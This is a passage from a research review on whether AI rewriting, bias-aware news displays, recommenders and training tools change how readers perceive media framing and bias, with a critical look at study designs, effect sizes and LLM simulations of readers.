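Feroz and Kunst conclude that perceived bias depends mainly on the frame, not on individual words. The gap between their studies supports this, particularly for trustworthiness, where the two confidence intervals don't overlap. But participants weren't randomly assigned to one kind of editing or the other. The studies used different people and took place three months apart, so the headlines were old by the second one.

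The reframing also changes the headline's meaning. The original writer asserts that the order is a license to discriminate, whereas the reframed version attributes that view to unnamed people. When other conservatives compared the pairs, they judged that a factual claim had been added, removed or changed 38% of the time for reframed versions and 24% of the time for versions with milder words. The results held after the researchers adjusted for how similar in meaning people thought each pair was. Even so, some of the gain in trust may have come from the weaker claim being easier to accept.

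A fall in perceived bias also doesn't show that the headlines became more neutral, because the model wrote for conservatives, and conservatives liked the result better. The researchers note that their method, which removed cues that put opponents on their guard, would also make a false story seem more trustworthy.

The study tested responses to headlines and did not measure issue opinion or affective polarisation, so it does not show whether reframing changes minds. A Republican who is more open to a piece on civil rights may still reject its argument and think no better of Democrats.

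### Why some single words do matter

*Can AI Debias the News?* cites *Partisan language in a polarized world* (Walker, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) as evidence that neutral wording makes opponents see more fairness. In two experiments with 1,121 Democrats and Republicans, that paper measured trust in a speaker and attitudes to the event described, which are slightly different from perceived fairness.

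In *More biased = more trustworthy?* (Dolan, 2025), participants read statements by fictional people about a contested event. One speaker might say that a law would "expand voting rights", another that it would "reduce election security", and a third that it would "expand mail-in voting". Everyone in the first experiment also got a factual account of the event. People still rated speakers who used the other party's language as less trustworthy, less moral and more closed-minded than neutral speakers. Neutral wording was the best way to win trust from both parties at once.

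This seems to conflict with the failure of the milder words in MSNBC headlines. The likely explanation is that only some substitutions change the frame. "Voting rights" and "election security" bring different considerations to mind, while replacing "license" with "permission" leaves the accusation unchanged. If so, an AI system that targets emotive vocabulary will change the words that matter least.

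Walker and colleagues also found that people trusted speakers who used their own side's language more than speakers who used neutral language, which gives an outlet with a loyal audience a reason to keep its language partisan. In the MSNBC study, Democrats who read reframed headlines showed no such preference. Perhaps the headlines kept enough criticism of Trump to satisfy them, but neither set of experiments tested that.

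The second experiment on partisan language measured opinions, which the headline study did not. Descriptions in a party's own language pushed its supporters further towards that party's position on the event, especially when they had few other details. In Walker's 2023 dissertation, *The Effect of Strategic Language on Perceptions of Actions and Speakers*, more knowledge also reduced the influence of wording but did not remove it. Participants judged both flattering and unflattering descriptions of an act to be largely truthful. Wording can therefore shift readers' opinions without seeming dishonest to them, and a low bias rating does not prove that a frame had no influence.

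### Can AI stand in for the readers?

Testing every rewrite on hundreds of people is slow, so a newsroom might prefer to use a language model to predict how readers would react. Feroz and Kunst tried this by simulating each of their participants. They gave the model the person's age, gender, race, party, familiarity with each topic and scores on several questionnaires, then had it rate the same headlines in that person's place.

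The table shows how each rating changed when the headline was rewritten, with o3-mini playing the simulated readers. The figures for reframing come from an analysis that pooled people and simulated readers, so they differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Rating | Milder words: Republicans | Milder words: simulated Republicans | Reframed: Republicans | Reframed: simulated Republicans | Reframed: Democrats |
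|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias against own side (0 to 6) | −0.09 | −0.44 | −0.38 | −0.96 | +0.05 |
| Trustworthy (1 to 7) | +0.05 | +0.27 | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.14 |
| Tells the whole story (1 to 7) | −0.01 | +0.25 | +0.19 | +0.48 | +0.03 |
| Open to the perspective (1 to 7) | +0.04 | +0.29 | +0.32 | +0.53 | +0.10 |

A newsroom relying on the simulation would have adopted the milder words, which had no effect on real readers. For the reframed headlines, the simulation got the direction right but predicted a fall in perceived bias among Republicans more than twice as large as the actual one. Its estimate for trustworthiness was much closer to the real result.

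The researchers repeated the exercise with five other OpenAI models. All five predicted benefits from the milder words and overestimated how much reframing would reduce perceived bias. GPT-5, the newest, was the least accurate on three of the four ratings. Three models also predicted a backfire among liberals that did not happen. Later models or those from other companies might do better, but using a larger or newer model did not prevent these errors here.

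The simulations were also wrong about who would respond. They predicted that reframing would work best on people with a strong political identity. Among real participants, strength of identity made no detectable difference, while people with little trust in the media responded most. Familiarity shows the same problem. In the first study, people who had seen a topic in the news found headlines about it far more trustworthy, and the simulated readers hardly reacted to familiarity at all. (Some people may just tick high numbers on every question, which would inflate that link among the humans.)

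Simulation has been more accurate in other research. Feroz and Kunst cite a replication of 156 psychology experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, though they usually overestimated the size. Simulation may be good enough for discarding hopeless ideas, but it is a poor basis for concluding that an edit works, because the simulations showed improvements whether or not human readers reported them.

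### Rating an article after seeing another version

All the ratings so far come from people who had seen only one version of a text. A direct test of a counter-frame would have people read two differently framed articles, then rate the first article, its outlet and the news as a whole. For partisans, it would matter whether the first outlet was on their own side or the other. Neither the Beirut experiment nor the headline studies ran such a test, so their results for friendly or hostile outlets don't show how comparing articles would affect ratings.

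Feroz and Kunst showed a separate group of 100 conservatives the original headlines and the milder versions side by side. This group rated the originals as more biased, at 63.1 compared with 59.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. That 3.7-point difference equals about 0.22 on the main study's 0-to-6 scale, which is at the very edge of that study's confidence interval. The result therefore doesn't establish that seeing both versions makes slant easier to notice. People in the main study, who saw only one version, may have reacted almost as much, with a difference too small for that study to detect.

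In the other case, *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) used language models to rewrite a whole article about local officials who doubted they could count on FEMA, the US disaster agency. The new versions were either balanced or one-sided, and either neutral or highly emotional. About 45 people read each version, and another 45 read the original.

Average ratings of bias ranged from 4.80 to 5.36 on a seven-point scale, and the original version got 5.0. The one-sided versions left out opposing views, but readers did not reliably rate them as more biased than the balanced ones. We would expect this if people need a comparison to notice an omission. However, the groups were small, and the margin of error on the difference between any two was about 0.4 SD, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Readers rated the emotional, balanced version as the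 most biased, and Khatiwada and colleagues link this high rating to hostile media perception, but no difference between any two versions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Afterwards, the readers of the rewritten versions learned that AI had altered the article, saw the original and rated the article again. Perceived bias hardly changed, and trust fell by about a quarter of a point. Trust could have fallen because readers saw what had changed or because they learned that AI had changed it, and the experiment can't separate the two because it revealed both at once. The two could also have had opposite effects on perceived bias.

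### Rewriting an article is not the same as recommending one

Every conservative in the MSNBC study saw opposing news. The study compared a sharp and a soft version of the same liberal headline, so an editor can learn from it which version conservatives will receive better. Since no group went without the liberal headlines, the study can't show whether seeing either version changes conservatives' view of the conservative outlet they read first.

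Showing readers a second article lets them compare it with the first, whereas a rewrite replaces the original framing before they see it. With a rewrite, perceived bias can therefore fall without readers learning anything about framing.

Pointing out slant may instead lower trust. *The Impact of Highlighting Subjective Language on Perceived News Trustworthiness* found, based on 1,334 evaluations of articles, that highlighting subjective sentences modestly lowered readers' trust. A site that judged its tools by trust alone would therefore choose rewriting over highlighting, even if highlighting taught readers more.

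Rewriting also changes the other side's message. Even if the model makes no errors, a reader who sees only the softened headline does not learn how strongly liberals object to the order on civil rights. A recommender that shows the original headline lets readers see how strong the objection is, but it also keeps the wording that makes many conservatives dismiss it.

A site could recommend an opposing article under a reframed headline. The gain in openness suggests that more conservatives might then read the article, although the researchers measured stated willingness rather than clicks. Readers who clicked would find the article still in its original frame and might feel misled. Rewriting the article too would avoid this mismatch, but it could weaken the counter-frame so much that it fails to persuade or even backfires.

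## Experiments with displays and recommenders that show differently framed articles

A news display can put several versions of a story side by side, so it offers the most direct test of whether competing frames raise bias awareness. *Mitigating Media Bias* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2008), a paper by computer scientists in South Korea, proposed an early display of this kind, a news site called NewsCube that would group articles by the aspect of an event they emphasized. Its example was a dispute over land for a US military base, which one article headlined "Police, Soldiers Evict Protesters from U.S. Base Site" and another "More Violence Looms in Planned Rally at U.S. Base Site". The police are the main actors in the first article and the protesters in the second.

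NewsCube picked out words from each headline and opening sentence. It gave more weight to words that came early, appeared often or stood in long passages, and then grouped articles with similar weighted words. The designers also planned a "counter-view recommendation", which would track what a reader opened, then suggest an article on another aspect or move one to a more prominent place on the page. *NewsCube* (2009) presented the service along with user studies. A later lab study, *Does clustered presentation lead readers to diverse selections?*, only partly replicated the results on reading behaviour.

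### How Newsalyze sorts the news

*Newsalyze*, the system that produced the budget-deal display with the "sham" article, groups articles by how they portray people. It works in five steps.

1. Someone gives the system links to articles about one event, and it extracts the headlines and text.
2. It finds every mention of a person and works out which mentions refer to the same one. This is hard because outlets use different names, so one paper's "freedom fighters" may be another's "terrorists".
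3. A language model, trained on more than 11,000 hand-labelled sentences from the news, rates each mention as positive, neutral or negative.
4. The system finds the person whom the coverage mentions most. It then sorts the articles into three groups, depending on whether they portray that person mostly positively, mostly negatively or in a mixed way.
5. It shows the most representative article from each group side by side, with a main article above them and a list of other headlines below.

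A second version of step 4 uses everyone in the story. For each person in an article, the system calculates

portrayal = Σ (weight × sentiment) ÷ mentions of the article's most-mentioned person

Each mention has a sentiment of 1, 0 or −1, and mentions near the start of the article get more weight. Suppose an article mentions Trump four times, three times negatively and once neutrally, and mentions Nancy Pelosi twice, once positively and once neutrally. If all the weights are 1, Trump gets −3 ÷ 4 = −0.75 and Pelosi gets 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. Dividing both by four keeps a person who appears only briefly from counting as much as the main person. A standard clustering method then sorts the articles into three groups, so that articles in the same group have similar scores.

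Sentiment towards people is only a rough substitute for a frame. An article attacking Trump for spending too much would be grouped with one attacking him for spending too little. Hamborg and colleagues found that the method worked less well on coverage of the Australian bushfires, which was mostly about damage to nature and the economy.

### Random groups also raised awareness

The researchers tested their displays on US workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people to do small online tasks. The first round, with 260 people, showed no significant trends, and 35% of participants found the display unclear, for instance because they couldn't tell where the groupings came from. The researchers added short explanations and ran a second round with 98 people, who each worked through three events.

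This second pre-study used a conjoint design, in which each person sees a random combination of features. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature changes the answers on average. The baseline was a plain list of headlines, similar to Google News. After each display, people answered several questions on a ten-point scale, including whether the display had encouraged them to compare the articles.

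Hamborg and colleagues found that grouping the articles by outlet into left, centre and right raised the combined score by 7.83 compared with the plain list. Grouping them by sentiment towards the main person raised it by 6.13. But grouping them at random also raised it, by 5.76 (p = .016).

Sorting by sentiment therefore added only 0.37 to the effect of random sorting, and each of these estimates has a standard error of at least 2. Almost all of the effect could have come from a layout that presents articles as opposing perspectives. The researchers took the random result as a sign that merely pointing out possible bias raises awareness.

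They still argued, based on reading the groups, that sentiment groups show frames that are really in the articles. For the budget deal, sorting by outlet gave readers "Trump Announces Deal On Debt Limit, Spending Caps" next to "Trump, Congress Clinch Debt-Limit Deal After Tense Negotiations", which frame the deal in similar ways. Sorting by sentiment brought up the "sham" article. An editor would have good reason to prefer the sentiment-based selection, but the readers' scores don't show that it helped them.

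### The main study

The main experiment had 160 participants. Each saw material on two of three events: a Tennessee abortion ban, gun control after the 2016 Orlando shooting, and the bushfires. The researchers had dropped the budget deal after people in the earlier rounds called it boring and complicated. For each event, most participants saw an overview and then two articles, while the others went straight to the articles. The researchers had shortened the articles to 300–400 words and removed pictures and outlet names.

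The researchers also varied the labels. With specific labels, readers saw group names such as "left" or "possibly contra" and an explanation of how the system had formed the groups. With generic labels, they saw names such as "Perspective 1" and were told only that the system had found three perspectives automatically.

The table shows how much each display raised bias awareness compared with the plain list, in percent. The last column covers only the second event each person saw.

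| How the display grouped articles | Labels | Both events | Second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, centre and right outlets | Specific | +21.34 | +23.54 |
| Sentiment towards the main person | Specific | +17.80 | +28.12 |
| Sentiment towards everyone | Generic | +17.54 | +26.46 |
| Sentiment towards the main person | Generic | +13.35 | +21.78 |
| Left, centre and right outlets | Generic | +8.46 (not significant) | +12.41 (not significant) |
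| Random | Generic | +6.73 (not significant) | +8.40 (not significant) |

These effects are large. If people were spread evenly over the displays, each display got about 40 answers, and the standard errors imply an effect of roughly 1 SD for the left, centre and right groups with specific labels. The same rough calculation gives an effect of about a quarter of an SD for random groups.

This time the random groups did not differ significantly from the plain list, but the doubt from the pre-study remains because the 95% confidence interval for random groups runs from about −5 to +18. The fairest test of the sorting compares random groups with sentiment groups that have the same generic labels. Grouping by the main person did 6.6 points better than random, but this gap could easily be due to chance. Grouping by everyone did 10.8 points better, a more promising result but of borderline statistical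 significance. The study therefore gives some evidence that content matters, but it doesn't show how much.

### What else could explain the effect

The two rows for left, centre and right outlets contain the same articles in the same groups, but the effect fell from 21.34 to 8.46 when the labels and explanations were generic. Hamborg and colleagues suggest that much of the original effect came from an idea Americans already know, that the left and the right disagree. Of those who saw the original version, 20% praised it as easy to understand. A reader who sees "left" above one headline and "right" above another may expect a contrast before reading either.

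Among people who saw the sentiment groups with specific labels for the main person, 30% found the descriptions somewhat confusing or too technical. On the first event, only the left, centre and right display with specific labels had a significant effect. On the second, the sentiment displays did at least as well as that one, and mostly better. The researchers think people had by then learned how framing works and could understand the unfamiliar groups.

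Participants in experiments often guess what the researchers hope to find, and some answer accordingly, which could also explain the result. The main question was whether people had wanted to compare articles, and the display had just shown them three to compare. Anyone who hadn't guessed the purpose on the first event would have known it by the second, after answering a page of questions about viewpoints and disagreement. People who saw the plain list answered the same questions, so guessing from the questions alone wouldn't make the groups differ. But a layout full of perspectives makes the hoped-for answer more obvious than a list does.

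The question also measures only half of bias awareness, since it covers readiness to compare articles but not the ability to do so. The researchers did ask people to choose the more biased of two articles, but they had no independent analysis of the articles' frames to check the choices against. They asked about attitudes to the issues only before showing the displays, so the study can't show whether those attitudes changed. They suggest a longer study of real use, which could show whether people who say they want to compare articles actually do.

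### After the overview, an ordinary article

People do most of their reading on the page of a single article, where the *Newsalyze* tools had little effect. The researchers tried colored highlights on sentences about people, a scale showing where the article stood among the others, and tags showing its political side. The highlights had a small effect when an article had three to seven of them in two colors (+2.58, p = .046). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested many combinations and the result was just under the usual threshold. Of the readers who saw more than seven highlights, 30% felt overwhelmed.

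An overview might still change how people read the articles that follow. In the main study, only the overview based on sentiment towards the main person had such an effect, and it was mild (+4.64). In an earlier experiment, *Enabling News Consumers to View and Understand Biased News Coverage* (2021), Spinde, Hamborg and colleagues showed a random portion of 122 people a display modelled on AllSides, a website that shows left, centre and right coverage of the same story. Everyone then read three articles, two of them on voter fraud claims and immigration restrictions, and rated how biased the journalist was, how extreme the article was and how impartially it treated the issue.

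The overview made no significant difference. Spinde and colleagues suspected that readers resist views unlike their own and that forcing such views on them may increase their resistance. Their experiment didn't test that explanation, and there are simpler ones. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate effect. An overview could also make one article look more slanted and another less so, which would leave the average unchanged even though readers' judgements had improved.

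The two experiments are compatible, since readers can want to compare articles without judging the next article differently. For a recommender, changing how readers judge the next article is harder than making them want to compare articles, and probably more valuable.

### Warnings, highlights and labels

The small samples left it unclear whether marking bias in an article's text can work. Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022), in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, ran a much larger test with 985 Americans. Each person read one slanted article about abortion or gun laws. The liberal articles came from HuffPost and the *Washington Post*, and the conservative ones from Breitbart, though readers did not see the outlets' names. The researchers randomly added any combination of three aids:

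- a warning before the article, with an example of one-sided language and the advice "Don't be fooled"
- highlights on biased phrases, with a short explanation when the reader moved the cursor over them
- a bar after the article that placed its source on a scale from left to right

Readers then rated the article on five scales, such as fairness and trustworthiness. The researchers call this measure media bias awareness, but it is closer to perceived bias, because a higher score means only that the reader rated the article less favorably.

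The warning raised this score by about 0.19 SD and the highlights raised it by about 0.32 SD (converted from the paper's figures). The left-right bar had no significant effect on it. All three aids made readers see liberal articles as slightly more liberal and conservative articles as slightly more conservative, so the bar showed readers which way an article leaned without making them think the article was less fair.

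Every article in the experiment was slanted, so a rise in perceived bias was an improvement. But readers who had become suspicious of everything would have produced the same rise. Spinde and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how the aids would affect ratings of neutral articles, which a study would have to measure to test whether the aids help readers tell slanted articles from neutral ones.

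Readers' politics had a much larger effect on how much bias they saw than any of the aids did. Liberals saw more bias in conservative articles and conservatives saw more in liberal ones, and the aids neither widened nor narrowed this gap overall. This result counts against two of the theories discussed earlier. Dissonance theory suggests that pointing out bias makes readers defensive, which should have widened the gap. The gap should have narrowed if the aids had made partisans judge articles fairly.

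The aids also had no general effect on readers' opinions about abortion or gun laws, which they rated before and after reading the article. Whether the article was liberal or conservative had no detectable effect on those opinions either (p = .105), so there may have been little influence for the aids to protect against. The experiment therefore can't show whether noticing bias weakens the effect of a frame that does persuade.

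In *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news*, Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks (2023) ran two experiments that tested only political labels. They used three neutral articles, on subjects such as seaweed on Florida's beaches, and told readers that the article leaned left, leaned right or was in the centre, or showed them no label. Among the 352 people in the analysis, the labels had no effect on perceived bias, but liberals found an article less credible when it was labelled as leaning right (4.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.24 without a label).

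A second experiment showed 616 people slanted articles with labels that were either accurate or falsely described the articles as unbiased. Again the labels had no consistent effect on perceived bias or credibility. Some participants said they would use such labels in future to choose news in a more one-sided way, so the labels could also help readers avoid counter-frames.

These results are consistent with the strong effect of the words "left" and "right" in *Newsalyze*, where the labels organized several articles and encouraged readers to compare them. A label on a single article gives readers a category but no other article to compare it with.

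### Showing the pattern instead of the article

A tool can also show how an outlet covers the news overall. In *Media Bias Detector*, Wang, Haider and colleagues (2025) built a dashboard for ten large US publishers. A large language model labels each article by its topic, how positive or negative it is, and whether it leans towards Democrats or Republicans. Users can see, for instance, how often each outlet wrote about Joe Biden's age.

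The researchers first interviewed 13 people who worked in or studied news and politics. These experts spent ten minutes comparing two outlets with ordinary online tools and ten minutes with the dashboard, always in that order. The 11 who completed both tasks rated the dashboard and the ordinary tools almost equally for sharpening their awareness of bias. They rated the dashboard notably higher only for giving them useful numbers to compare. A sample this small could have hidden a real benefit, and people who had studied or written about news for years may have had little to learn in ten minutes.

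In a follow-up survey, 150 ordinary news consumers answered questions about coverage, used the dashboard to look up the answers, and then answered again. At first, those who knew the *Wall Street Journal* were almost evenly split on whether its economic coverage was pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral. Afterwards, 101 of the 150 chose neutral, which was the dashboard's classification. The number who thought economic news was generally negative fell from 104 to 61. The number who correctly answered whether Fox News or the *New York Times* had written more about Biden's age rose only from 107 to 127, since most people had already guessed Fox.

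The *Journal* result shows how a tool can lower perceived bias by giving readers better information, assuming the model's labels are right. But the survey had no control group, and participants had looked up the same answers minutes earlier, so their final answers may reflect short-term memory more than a lasting change of view. Looking up an outlet's record also didn't require them to notice how an article was framed.

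Nearly half of the survey participants mostly trusted the labels, and another third trusted them somewhat. Learning that AI had produced the labels made no difference to trust on average, but trust rose when Wang and colleagues explained that people checked samples of the model's work.

### Recommenders and opinions

The studies so far mainly examined how readers judge the news, while several experiments with recommenders focused more on readers' political views. The results of these experiments are less encouraging, and few of them showed people two accounts of the same event.

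*Towards Attitudinal Change in News Recommender Systems* (Jeng, Starke and Trattner, 2023) reports a pilot study for a recommender that might one day change attitudes to climate change. The researchers measured the environmental concern of 180 Americans, then had each of them read and rate ten *Washington Post* articles. People who were more concerned liked the articles more (a correlation of 0.42). The researchers measured concern only once, so they could not tell whether reading changed it. All the articles were neutral or in favor of climate action, so nobody saw a sceptical framing.

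Its most relevant finding is that readers' concern and how much they liked an article were unrelated to how positive or negative its language was. An article about melting ice and one about the cost of climate policy may both be negative, so a recommender that used general sentiment to find a second viewpoint could easily pick an article with the same viewpoint and a different tone. *Newsalyze* partly avoids this problem by measuring sentiment towards particular people, which helps only when the story is about people.

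#### Five weeks with a diverse feed

The most encouraging result comes from *Benefits of Diverse News Recommendations for Democracy* (Heitz, Lischka et al., 2022), a study in Switzerland. For five weeks, participants used a phone app built for the study, which showed articles from six German-language outlets but hid the outlets' names. One group received articles that matched their own politics, another received a mix from across the political spectrum, and a control group received the newest articles first.

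The app inferred an article's politics by averaging the political scores of everyone in the control group who had read it for more than ten seconds. It gave readers who liked the article for its political content three times the weight of those who only read it, gave no weight to readers who disliked it for its political content, and doubled the weight of readers who saved it. An article popular with left-wing readers therefore counted as left-wing, regardless of how it was framed. The diverse feed included at least one article for every political position, but it did not pair articles about the same event.

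At the end of the experiment, participants with the diverse feed were more tolerant of opposing views, especially conservatives. They found the app about as useful as the other participants did. Heitz and colleagues conclude that diverse recommendations can reduce polarization.

That conclusion is based on 28 people in the diverse group, compared with 35 in the matching group and 88 in the control group, so the margin of error on the difference between the diverse and control groups is about 0.43 standard deviations. The final survey also left out most people who had used the app for less than three hours, which reduced the sample from 265 to 151. People who kept using a feed full of opposing views may have been more tolerant to begin with. Tolerance here means being able to see and follow the other side's arguments, which someone can do without changing their mind or feeling warmer towards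 the other party.

#### Larger experiments, smaller effects

*It ain't easy* (2024) describes an experiment with 715 people that varied how many alternative voices the news included (few, some or many) and how strongly its language urged readers to act. The experiment measured participants' support for policies, tolerance of political decisions and of other groups, and willingness to take part in politics. News diversity had at best very small effects on any of these. Extreme diversity may also have made people less satisfied with what they read.

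With about 240 people at each level of diversity, this experiment had a margin of error of roughly 0.18 SD, so it could have detected the smallest effect that would have been statistically significant in the Swiss study. But its participants saw the news only once. Both results could be right if tolerance grows slowly over weeks of reading. If the Swiss result instead reflects who stayed in the study, only the larger experiment is informative.

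*Divided by the Algorithm?* (Ludwig, Grote and colleagues, 2023) measured affective polarisation directly, along with polarisation of opinions and how divided people thought society was. In this German experiment, 750 people were given news about refugees and migration. One recommender offered articles similar to those the person had already read. Two others did the same, but one also favoured negative articles and the other a balance of positive and negative ones. A control group got random articles.

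The researchers found little evidence that the recommenders changed any of the three kinds of polarisation overall. However, people who spent longer reading with the negative recommender became more affectively polarised, while those who spent longer with the balanced one became less polarised in their opinions. Reading time may not be the cause, because people chose how long to read. Someone who already dislikes the other side may enjoy negative articles and read more of them.

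"Balanced" in this experiment refers to mood, not viewpoint, so the experiment did not test counter-frames. It still suggests a risk for sites that recommend them. Many striking counter-frames are hostile, like the "sham" headline, so a recommender that looks for the sharpest contrast may choose the most hostile article. If negative news does increase affective polarisation, such a site could make readers both more aware of framing and more hostile.

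There is even less evidence of an effect on votes. In *When Recommender Systems Select Political News*, Lischka, Heitz and colleagues (2023) varied how visible political parties were in recommended news but could not attribute differences in voting behaviour to the recommendations.

The table shows which outcomes these experiments covered, with a dash where a study has no main result on an outcome. No experiment measured all four outcomes, and the studies with the clearest gains in awareness have no results on opinion or affective polarisation.

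| Study | Perceived bias | Bias awareness | Issue opinion | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamborg and colleagues, pre-study | Little change for single articles | Higher, even with random groups | – | – |
| Hamborg and colleagues, main study | Little change for single articles | Higher wish to compare | Measured only before reading | – |
| Spinde and colleagues, overview | No significant change for later articles | – | – | – |
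| Spinde and colleagues, aids | Higher with a warning or highlights | Slightly sharper sense of an article's political side | No general change | – |
| Bruchmann and colleagues | No consistent change | – | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Beliefs about outlets moved towards the tool's labels | Experts' ratings barely differed | – | – |
| Jeng and colleagues | – | – | Concern measured once, so no test of change | – |
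| Heitz and colleagues | – | – | – | Not directly; higher tolerance of opposing views |
| *It ain't easy* | – | – | Very small change at best | Not directly; very small change in tolerance at best |
| Ludwig and colleagues | – | – | Little overall change in polarisation of opinions | Little overall change |

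## Experiments that teach or warn readers about framing

Warnings and highlights shown with a slanted article can make readers rate it as more biased. Most articles have neither, so training experiments remove them and test people on new material. Ideally, trained readers would identify more of the slanted articles without rating neutral ones as biased.

### Discernment or suspicion

A hypothetical reader goes through ten slanted and ten neutral articles and flags the ones that seem slanted. Before training, the reader flags 5 of the slanted articles and 2 of the neutral ones. A simple measure of discernment is the share of slanted articles flagged minus the share of neutral articles flagged, which here is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

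After good training, the reader might flag 8 slanted articles and still only 2 neutral ones, which doubles discernment to 0.6. After bad training, the reader might flag 8 slanted articles and 5 neutral ones, which leaves discernment at 0.3 because the reader has only become more suspicious. An experiment that used only slanted articles would show a rise from 5 to 8 in both cases, and both would look like greater awareness.

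| | Slanted articles flagged | Neutral articles flagged | Discernment | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| After good training | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| After bad training | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Flagging everything | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.67 |

The last column shows a score that computer scientists often use to grade classifiers:

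F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed slanted articles)

F1 doesn't count neutral articles that readers correctly leave unflagged, so it can rise when readers merely become more suspicious. In this example, a reader who flags every article gets a higher F1 score than the untrained reader.

Suspicion also does more damage when slanted articles are rare. If 20 of 100 articles are slanted, the untrained reader flags 10 slanted and 16 neutral articles. After bad training, the reader flags 16 slanted and 40 neutral articles, so the share of correct flags falls from 38% to 29%.

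Even the difference in rates can rise without readers getting better at recognizing slant. Signal detection theory assumes that a reader forms an impression of how slanted each article is and flags everything above some threshold. Training can make the impressions more accurate (better discrimination) or just lower the threshold (a change in response bias). Suppose a trusting reader flags 10% of slanted articles and just under 2% of neutral ones, a difference of about 8 percentage points. If the reader's impressions of slanted and neutral articles follow two bell curves of equal width, lowering the threshold alone could raise these rates to 50% and 20%, which would almost quadruple measured discernment, to 30 points.

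Researchers can avoid this by asking for ratings instead of yes-or-no flags and calculating both rates at every possible threshold. Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the chance that the reader rates a random slanted article as more slanted than a random neutral one. The area is 0.5 if the reader is guessing and 1 if they always rate slanted articles as more slanted than neutral ones.

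### Practice with labelled sentences

*Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of whether people keep noticing slant once the labels are gone. In its first experiment, 470 people rated how strongly they agreed that each of 23 sentences from US news outlets was biased. One group saw yellow highlights on the sentences that trained experts had called biased, a second saw highlights chosen by a language model, and a control group saw none. Everyone then rated 23 new sentences without highlights.

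Averaged over both rounds, the experts' labels improved F1 scores by 0.42 SD compared with the control group, and the AI labels improved them by 0.23 SD. These figures overstate what people learned. Answers were scored against the experts' labels, so in the first round people who saw those labels could score well by copying the highlights.

On the new sentences, readers who had seen the experts' labels outscored the control group by 0.25 SD, and those who had seen the AI labels did so by 0.21 SD. The result for the AI labels fell just short of statistical significance (p = .077). AI labels may therefore teach almost as well as expert ones, but there is some doubt about whether they teach anything. The control group also improved by 0.21 SD in the second round. Practice could explain that, or the second set of sentences may have been easier, since everyone saw the two sets in the same order.

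The second experiment moved from sentences to articles, with 846 Americans. In the training round, they compared two articles about the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who shot three people during unrest in Wisconsin in 2020, and chose the more biased one. The researchers randomly combined three kinds of label:

- underlining on biased phrases
- grey shading on biased sentences, for some people with a more neutral rewording
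- dotted underlining on phrases typical of the left or the right

Afterwards, everyone read an unlabelled article about the launch of the James Webb Space Telescope and marked what they thought was biased. People who had trained with underlined phrases scored roughly 0.45 SD higher (converted from the paper's figures). Shaded sentences helped about as much on their own but gave no further benefit when combined with underlined phrases. The political labels slightly lowered scores. Conservatives were less accurate overall and gained less from the shaded sentences, but underlined phrases still helped after the researchers took politics into account.

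Both experiments used F1, so we can't tell from them whether people became more discerning or more suspicious. In the telescope test, people could mark as little as they liked and many missed biased sentences, so training that only encouraged them to mark more could have raised their scores. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report correct flags and false alarms separately.

The gains also did not extend to judging whole articles. During training, only the political labels helped people choose the more biased of the two articles, raising correct choices from 62.7% to 70.8%. Underlined phrases made no significant difference, even while the underlining was visible. A reader with two accounts of the budget deal has to make this kind of comparison. Practice on loaded phrases should help the reader notice the word "sham", but probably not the subtler slant of the "deal" article.

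Participants took the test minutes after training, and the instructions told them to look for bias. People scrolling through a feed get no such reminder. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that there is good evidence that inoculation helps people recognise misinformation techniques when asked, but much less evidence that they then notice them unprompted.

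### Readers who correct the labels

A news site could also let readers practise spotting bias by checking an AI's labels. Hinterreiter, Wessel and colleagues (2024) built *NewsUnfold*, a site that highlights sentences in yellow if a classifier labels them biased and in grey if it does not. Readers can agree or disagree with each label.

Before launching it, the researchers tested the design on 206 people, all of whom first read an introduction to media bias. One group judged sentences with highlights, another saw highlights on every other sentence, and a control group saw none. The highlights led people to give more feedback, but all three groups agreed with expert judgements about equally well, with F1 scores of 0.57 to 0.58. This counts against the idea that AI highlights teach readers to see bias, although the study did not test people later without highlights.

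The public site had 187 visitors in one week in March 2023, and 33 of them rated sentences. Their majority verdicts matched the experts' on 91% of 310 sentences. In 25 of the 28 disagreements, the experts saw bias and the readers did not, so the readers were not overly suspicious. But these readers had chosen to visit a site about media bias, and the highlights may have influenced their answers.

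Adding the readers' verdicts to the training data raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.804 to 0.824. Almost all of the 13 people who filled in a survey thought the site made them read more critically, but the researchers did not test whether it had. NewsUnfold is therefore better evidence that reader feedback can improve AI labels than that the labels can make people read more critically.

### The dispute over inoculation games

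Misinformation researchers have argued for years about whether training makes people more discerning or just more suspicious, and they have far more data than framing researchers do. Much of the debate is about *Bad News*, an online game with more than a million players. Players spread misinformation in a simulated Twitter feed and earn followers by using six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and attacks on opponents. In early studies, people rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing, which the game's developers took as a sign that it worked.

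In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham re-analysed those studies using signal detection theory. In all but two, players had become more likely to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true from false. Both exceptions had flaws. In one, the true headlines were such well-known stories that almost everyone believed them from the start. In the other, a study of 1,002 people in India, everyone saw the same set of headlines before the game and the same second set afterwards, so the second set may have been easier.

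Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, tested that explanation on 150 Indian participants. They used the Indian study's headlines but swapped the two sets for about half the participants. The improvement was only 0.04 SD, compared with 0.45 SD in the original data. Players did not become significantly more suspicious either. The experiment was too small to rule out effects much below 0.3 SD, and each test had only two true headlines.

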